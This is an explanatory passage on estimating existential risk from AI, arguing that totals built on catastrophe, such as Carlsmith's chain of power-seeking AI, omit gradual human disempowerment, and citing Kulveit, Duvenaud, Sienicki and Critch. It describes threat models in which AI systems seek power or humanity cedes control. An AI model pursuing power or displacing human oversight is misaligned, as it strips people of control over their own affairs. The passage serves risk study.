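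Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice their loss of influence in time or manage to coordinate against it, partly because a growing economy could hide it. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind one that didn't, so the strongest economies could end up being those where people had the least power. They therefore regard most limits on AI as stopgaps. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that governments would also rush to relieve visible crises while the slower loss continued.

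David Duvenaud, another co-author, gives a historical example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The example shows that powerful, well-informed people can fail to protect their position. It is weaker evidence about humanity as a whole, because many other people gained from the aristocracy's decline, whereas gradual disempowerment would eventually harm almost everyone, including the executives and officials best placed to stop it.

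### Pathways without probabilities

Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) present a failure-mode analysis of how AI could cause extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. They describe a pathway to permanent disempowerment that has no initial accident. People hand important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose influence over those decisions, and end up with no realistic way to get it back.

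They don't assign the likelihood and detectability scores used in standard failure-mode analysis, and they don't estimate the probability of extinction. They represent human agency as a number from 0 to 1 but warn that the scale isn't calibrated. They are cautious because each step needs its own evidence. Proof that people have delegated a great deal doesn't show that the delegation is irreversible, and failure to recover by some date doesn't show that recovery is impossible.

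They do say how the probabilities should fit together:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without that catastrophe)

Gradual disempowerment belongs in the final term. Sienicki and Sienicki say an assessor who leaves that term out must explicitly assume it is zero. But they give much less help with estimating it, because they list the factors behind four routes to catastrophe (for misuse, these include capability, access and weak safeguards) but not those behind gradual disempowerment.

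### What a total leaves out

Several of the estimates discussed earlier leave out the term for gradual loss of influence. Carlsmith's chain requires AI systems that seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. Anthropic's August equation adds up the harm from misaligned computations, so it would give zero for a society that lost its influence to AI systems that behaved exactly as intended. Both estimates are reasonable for the questions they address, but neither measures the total risk from AI.

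Leaving gradual disempowerment out of the model can also make a policy look better than it is. In a hypothetical example, the risk of an existential outcome is 3% through catastrophe and 2% through gradual disempowerment. Alignment research cuts the catastrophe risk to 1%, but because people trust the improved systems, they hand over decisions faster, and the disempowerment risk rises to 3%. A report that counted only catastrophes would show the risk falling by two-thirds, when the total had fallen from 5% to 4%.

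Andrew Critch's published estimate is far higher. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. His figure is a personal judgement, and it is hard to fit into the formula. The deaths would come from causes such as pollution, resource depletion or war, so one assessor might classify the outcome as a catastrophe, while another might call it gradual because people had already lost control.

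If different teams estimate the two terms, they need to agree on that boundary. Otherwise, they could count the same future twice or not at all. An assessor who can't estimate the gradual term could still report "3%, excluding gradual disempowerment", so readers know what the figure covers.
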